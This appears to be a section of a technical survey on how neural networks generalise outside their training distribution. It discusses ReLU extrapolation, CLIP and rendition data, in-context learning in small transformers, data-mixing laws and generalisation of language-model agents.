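The design of a standard network acts as an implicit assumption about how the correct rule continues outside the hull. Most units in such networks are ReLUs, which output $\max(0, w\cdot x + b)$. In a network with one hidden layer, $w\cdot x + b$ changes sign at most once as we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, so each unit's output has at most one kink. Beyond the last kink, the network's prediction is a straight line.

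The last kink could still be far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost straight immediately outside the training range, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 for a linear fit.

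ReLU networks therefore extrapolate badly when the correct function keeps curving outside the training range. Xu and colleagues observed this for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Suppose three models fit $x^2$ perfectly between −1 and 1. A ReLU network that continues from the edge in a straight line with slope 2 predicts 5 at $x = 3$. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives constant predictions outside the training data (*Progression*, 2024), so it predicts about 1. A quadratic regression correctly predicts 9. We can't choose between these models using the training data, and the forest would have been right if the true function had levelled off at 1.

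A ReLU network may extrapolate incorrectly even when the correct function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs form a connected region that extends in every direction from the origin. A box of any size around the origin is enough, however far away the test inputs are. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never varied. Linear regression can still extrapolate from inputs that are always positive, but a ReLU network's slope can change where it has no data. Xu and colleagues relate this to training data that lacks some combinations of features, such as data in which camels appear only in deserts.

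A network's activation function and depth affect which functions it can extrapolate. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions well. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers.

Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *graph neural networks*, which pass information along the links of a network of points, can work on much larger graphs than those in training. To find the shortest route to a point, one adds the length of the last link to the shortest route to each neighbour, and takes the minimum:

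$$d(v) = \min_u \big[d(u) + w(u, v)\big].$$

If a graph network's design already includes the minimum operation, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. In experiments, graph networks with suitable designs and training data predicted well on graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths. Choosing a suitable design takes knowledge of the task, because a network without the built-in minimum can fit the training graphs just as well.

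## Does the hull account hold for large pretrained models?

The networks in earlier sections mostly trained on a few environments that researchers had chosen. Large pretrained models train on hundreds of millions of pictures or trillions of words from the web, and they often do well on test sets where smaller models do poorly. Broad training may have taught them to extrapolate, or it may have included so many environments that few tests lie outside the hull. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what was in the training data. In this section, "hull" means the mixture hull unless we name another.

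Much of the research uses CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned pictures. It turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes a picture's list similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, we compare its list with those for texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the text whose list is closest. CLIP models trained on web data recognise sketches and paintings far better than networks trained only on ImageNet photographs.

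### Removing drawings from the training data

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether CLIP recognises drawings because its training data contain many of them. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining 187 million pictures were *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, so the data still included the styles of the test pictures.

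Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted 200 million pictures. By keeping only the pictures that the classifiers were very sure about, they obtained 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the usual test sets. Finally, they trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million pictures, with these accuracies in per cent:

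| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| 57 million at random from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural training pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than a percentage point. On most rendition test sets, a model trained on natural pictures was about 40 per cent as accurate as one trained on the same number of random web pictures, and increasing that number from 4 million to 57 million didn't close the gap.

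This result supports the second explanation, that web data mainly widen the hull. It is weaker evidence that the hull itself matters, because it compares a kind of picture that occurs in training with one that doesn't. Removing the renditions also removed the training pictures closest to the test pictures, so distance from the training data would explain the result equally well.

The model trained on natural pictures could still extrapolate to some extent. It classified 17.8 per cent of renditions correctly, while random guessing among hundreds of categories would get less than 1 per cent right. Models trained on a larger number of natural pictures also needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

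### New styles and new combinations

Removing every kind of drawing is a severe test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, left out one style at a time and kept the others. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs of all categories, and added various pictures from DomainNet while keeping the size of the training set similar. The test pictures were always the same, for example sketches of a fixed group of categories, which we'll call the test categories:

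| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test categories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other categories | 19.2% |
| Other styles and sketches of other categories | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test categories | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles closed 43 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. The mixture hull can't explain this improvement, because no mixture of photographs, paintings and clip art contains sketches, so the test was outside the hull both before and after. Accuracy may have improved because some of the added styles are closer to sketches than photographs are. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one by one, some helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered the accuracy.

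The third row is surprising because adding sketches of other categories didn't raise the accuracy, and with the other styles present it lowered the accuracy by two points. As we saw in the last section, Mahajan and colleagues can guarantee good results on new combinations in the discrete affine hull, which we reach by adding and subtracting training combinations. Here, a sketch of a dog is a sketch of a cat, plus a photograph of a dog, minus a photograph of a cat. The extra sketches therefore put the test sketches inside this hull, and without any sketches in training they are outside it. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to models with a particular additive form, but it shows that we can't expect the same from CLIP.

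Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of the other categories, which were also possible answers in the test, the model may learn that sketches always show one of them. So they replaced those sketches with sketches of categories that weren't possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2 to 27.1 per cent without the other styles and from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent with them. An accuracy of 36.9 per cent closes 70 per cent of the gap.

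Nothing worked for DomainNet's quick drawings, which are simple doodles. After training on doodles of some categories, CLIP correctly classified 50.7 per cent of new doodles of those categories, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles of other categories. Captions that didn't mention the style made the model's final features for doodles more like those for other pictures, but accuracy on the other categories was only 0.7 per cent. Inside the network, doodles still activated different units from other pictures of the same categories. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model can apply what it has learned about a category in one style to another only if it processes the two styles similarly.

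### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

Many recent methods for domain generalisation fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on the training environments. As with the photographs in PACS, a test environment may be easy only because the pretraining data included similar pictures.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked at how the pretrained model represented each test picture before fine-tuning. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the model's features for the picture and its features for a text naming the correct category. They left out pictures that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the category's written name. They split the rest into two groups at 0.21.

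These are average accuracies on five DomainBed datasets, in per cent. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to the pretrained one:

| Model | High-scoring pictures | Low-scoring pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test environment too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM made the pretrained model worse, especially on pictures the model already represented well. CLIPood improved the model, but it still did much worse on low-scoring pictures than on high-scoring ones.

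Some of that difference exists because low-scoring pictures are harder. Even the model that had trained on the test environment did 15 points worse on them. CLIPood's shortfall relative to that model is a fairer measure. It was 6.3 points on high-scoring pictures and 18.7 on low-scoring ones. Much of the shortfall comes from one dataset of wildlife-camera pictures. On the other four datasets, CLIPood fell short by an average of 0.4 points on high-scoring pictures and 7.6 on low-scoring ones.

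The score that Teterwak and colleagues use to separate "in-pretraining" from "out-of-pretraining" pictures depends on the correct label and is almost the same quantity that CLIP uses to classify pictures. A low score therefore mostly means that the pretrained model had trouble with the picture, for whatever reason. Despite the groups' names, the score doesn't measure whether similar pictures were in the pretraining data. In many low-scoring pictures, the object was small and surrounded by other things.

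They also searched 400 million LAION pictures for the closest match to each test picture. The similarity of that match only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. So the experiment shows that fine-tuned models depend heavily on what they could do before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which test pictures lay outside the hull of the pretraining data.

### Small transformers with a known training mixture

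We can know the training mixture exactly for small artificial tasks. Several studies use *in-context learning*, where a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The prompt contains pairs $(x_1, f(x_1)), (x_2, f(x_2)), \dots$ and a new input, and the model has to predict the value of $f$ at that input. Each prompt has its own function, and an environment is a distribution over prompts. The models are small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

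In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained one transformer on an even mixture of dense linear functions, where all 20 input coordinates affect the output, and sparse ones, where only two do. With 16 examples in the prompt, this transformer did about as well on each kind of function as a transformer trained only on that kind. It had learned to identify the kind of function from the examples.

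This result fits the hull account, because a model with low risk on both kinds of prompt also has low risk on every mixture of them. The transformer even handled functions in which three to seven coordinates mattered, which lie inside the *factor* hull of the numbers 2 and 20. Its predictions for these functions differed from those of both specialised models.

In the next test, a transformer trained on an even mixture of straight lines and cosine waves predicted each of them well, but became erratic when the function was a weighted sum of a line and a wave. It did reasonably well only when one of the two had most of the weight. Such a sum is a convex combination of two *functions*, but it lies outside the hull of the prompt distributions. In a mixture of the training environments, half of the prompts may contain lines and half waves, but no prompt contains the sum of both. Yadlowsky and colleagues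 make the same distinction in a footnote.

Another test used waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions remained good for fairly rare frequencies but broke down for extremely rare ones. This roughly matches the hull account's prediction, although the boundary was gradual.

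Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a clear exception. Their tasks were linear functions $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with ten inputs, where $w$ is a point on the unit sphere. For training tasks, they drew $w$ from a cap of the sphere containing all points within an angle $\phi$ of a chosen pole. For test tasks, they drew $w$ from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

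When $\phi$ was below about 120 degrees, the transformer did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including 175 degrees from the pole. The change happened near the same angle with three inputs instead of ten, and with transformers of two, three or ten layers. With noisy examples, it happened at about 135 degrees.

If we treat $w$ as the list of factors that describes a task, these tests lie outside the factor hull. Every $w$ in a cap of 120 degrees has a component of at least $\cos 120° = -0.5$ along the pole, and so does any weighted average of them. A test at 175 degrees has a component of −0.996. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so every test outside the cap lies outside the hull, however large the cap is. The test at 175 degrees is therefore outside the hull for both a 90-degree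 and a 150-degree cap, yet the model fails it after training on the smaller cap and succeeds after training on the larger one.

The ideal predictor for tasks from the cap would take a weighted average of the training tasks that fit the examples in the prompt, so it could never leave the hull. The transformers trained on large caps instead behaved more like ordinary least squares, which works for every linear function. Those trained on small caps did better than least squares on short prompts from their own cap, because they could use what they had learned about the likely tasks.

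These transformers probably generalised because least squares solves every training and test task, so a model that learns it in training also gets the tests right. The transformer trained on lines and waves may have failed because a model can predict lines and waves separately without having any rule for their sum.

The training tasks also have to cover every direction. Goddard and colleagues mention an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. No weighted sum of the training vectors can equal such a test vector, even with negative weights. Any cap wider than a single point contains enough vectors for their affine combinations to cover the whole space. But covering every direction can't be sufficient, since transformers trained on small caps still failed outside them.

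The number of different tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Models trained on too few tasks only memorised them. Models trained on many tasks generalised within the cap if it was small and everywhere if it was large. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar switch from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows, whatever the test distribution.

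*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves a guarantee that is closer to the hull account. A transformer pretrained on a mixture of tasks of varying difficulty learns new tasks at the best possible rate for their difficulty, even if the test distribution has shifted by a limited amount. Ma and Wang measure the shift by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if the test includes tasks that could never occur in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover such tests.

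### Predicting loss from training proportions

Language models train on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and code. *Data-mixing laws* predict how the proportions developers choose will affect the loss on each source. These laws differ from the rule in the second section, that the risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the training risks. That rule applies when one fixed model is tested on different mixtures, whereas changing the training proportions produces a different model.

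Let $f_p$ be the model we get by training with proportions $p$. We can find out how its risk on each source depends on $p$ only by training models with different proportions. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that an exponential curve fits well:

$$R_{e_i}(f_p) \approx c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, p_j\Big).$$

The constants $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ come from training small models on various mixtures. Suppose the loss on code is $1 + 2e^{-3p}$, where $p$ is the share of code in the training data. A model trained with 25 per cent code then has a loss of 1.94, and one trained with 75 per cent has a loss of 1.21. The average is 1.58, but a model trained with 50 per cent code has a loss of 1.45. According to the law, the loss is convex in the mixture proportions whenever $k_i$ is positive, so a model trained on an intermediate mixture never has a higher loss on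 a source than the weighted average of the losses of models trained on the surrounding mixtures.

Ye and colleagues tested the law on mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages. They fitted it to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error on code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. They then used the law to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model, which did about as well as one trained on the standard mixture for 48 per cent more steps.

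They call these predictions interpolation because proportions always lie between 0 and 1. But a prediction is interpolation only if the mixtures already tried surround the new one. In an experiment with two sources, they tried shares of code from 25 to 75 per cent, so a prediction for 90 per cent would be extrapolation.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, also included model size and the amount of training data in their laws. They fitted the laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler of their two laws had an average error of 0.3 per cent on one collection of web text and 1.2 per cent on code. Their method can predict the loss on a source that isn't in the training mixture, but we first have to measure the losses of many small models on that source, and in domain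 generalisation we have no such data.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) argues that if the class of models is flexible enough, the best model for a mixture of sources is approximately the same mixture of the best models for each source. This mixture gives a document $x$ from source $i$ a probability of at least $p_i P_{e_i}(x)$, so its loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most $\log(1/p_i)$. If the source makes up 10 per cent of the training data, the excess is at most 2.3 for the whole document, or 0.0023 per token (a word or part of a word) in a document of 1,000 tokens. The proportions would therefore hardly affect an ideal model, as long as no source was extremely rare.

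Real models are affected much more, and Dai and Zheng (2026) give two reasons in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They assume that all sources require the same basic skills, such as grammar, but different specialised ones. First, a model can learn only a limited number of skills, so when added code makes rare programming skills more common in the data, the model has less room for rare skills from other sources. Second, a model learns a skill less precisely from few examples, so it helps to give more weight to sources that are hard to learn. The laws they derive from these assumptions fit the measured losses better than earlier laws and use fewer constants.

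A law that fits well doesn't always lead to a better mixture. *Aioli* (2024) found that a curve like that of Ye and colleagues explained an average of 99.1 per cent of the variation in loss across six settings. But *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that none of the mixing methods consistently beats using equal amounts of every source.

### Language-model agents in new environments

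Developers now also train language models as agents that shop on websites, run commands on a computer or use other software tools. Each of these settings is an environment in the sense used in the reinforcement-learning section. An agent trained in one may do better or worse in the others.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time. Most of them also improved in the other environments, but by less than in their own. But models with 7 billion parameters trained on BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows instructions, scored an average of 3.2 points lower in the other environments. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

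New versions of a familiar environment are much easier for a model than a different environment. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time in unseen ALFWorld environments, but only 5.7 per cent of the time in WebShop. When it also learned to predict the effects of its actions, these figures rose to 76.3 and 10.8 per cent.

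Training a language model to predict one environment can also improve its scores in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how environments respond to an agent, using reinforcement learning only on a computer terminal. Its score rose by 14.2 points on the terminal, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on other software tools. The hull of a single training environment contains only that environment, so the last three tests were outside it. But the model's general pretraining presumably covered a lot of material about software and the web, so the extra training may have brought out knowledge it already had.

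More training environments usually help. *RLVE* (2025) trained models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 automatically checked reasoning tasks and tested them on 50 other tasks. Larger sets consistently gave better results. Each task can generate unlimited examples, so the improvement wasn't just due to more data. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains beyond 500. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that adding environments soon stops helping if they are too similar.

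These results fit the hull account, because additional environments can only enlarge the hull, but they fit other explanations equally well. A new training environment may be close to a test environment without bringing that test environment inside the hull, or the model may learn a skill from the new environment that is useful everywhere.

The hull account predicts that agents do better in held-out environments that resemble mixtures of the training ones. In an exact mixture, the expected return is by definition the average of the training returns, so the useful tests are new environments that merely resemble the training ones. *EnvScaler* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It trained agents on artificial environments and measured how similar the descriptions of those environments' topics and tools were to those of the test environments. The gains did not depend mainly on this similarity,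 which counts against both the hull account and a simple distance account. However, two environments with very different descriptions may still require the same skills. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise found that how well agents kept their abilities in new environments depended largely on how much planning the training environment involved.

### When the training mixture is unknown

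For most large models, we can't tell whether a test environment lies inside the hull, because companies rarely publish their training data. The method described earlier for estimating distance from the hull doesn't help, since it needs samples from every training environment.

Even public data are hard to search. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had all 200 million pictures but couldn't say exactly how many were renditions. With the usual settings, their classifiers labelled 14 per cent as renditions and 25 per cent as ambiguous; with strict settings, the figures were 8 and 64 per cent. For text, it isn't obvious what the environments are. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that tasks, mixtures and convex combinations are harder to define for natural language than for their artificial functions.

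A model may still do badly on a test environment that appears in its training data. If we count that environment as one of the training environments, it lies inside the hull, however rare it is. But as we saw in the second section, the risk there can be as high as the pooled risk divided by the environment's share of the data. For renditions, which make up at least 7.9 per cent of the data, this limit is no more than 13 times the pooled risk. For a style that makes up one picture in 100,000, it is 100,000 times the pooled risk, which is too high to guarantee anything. The web contains a few examples of almost everything, so a large model's training hull may include most test environments, but we can't tell from this how well the model will do on them.
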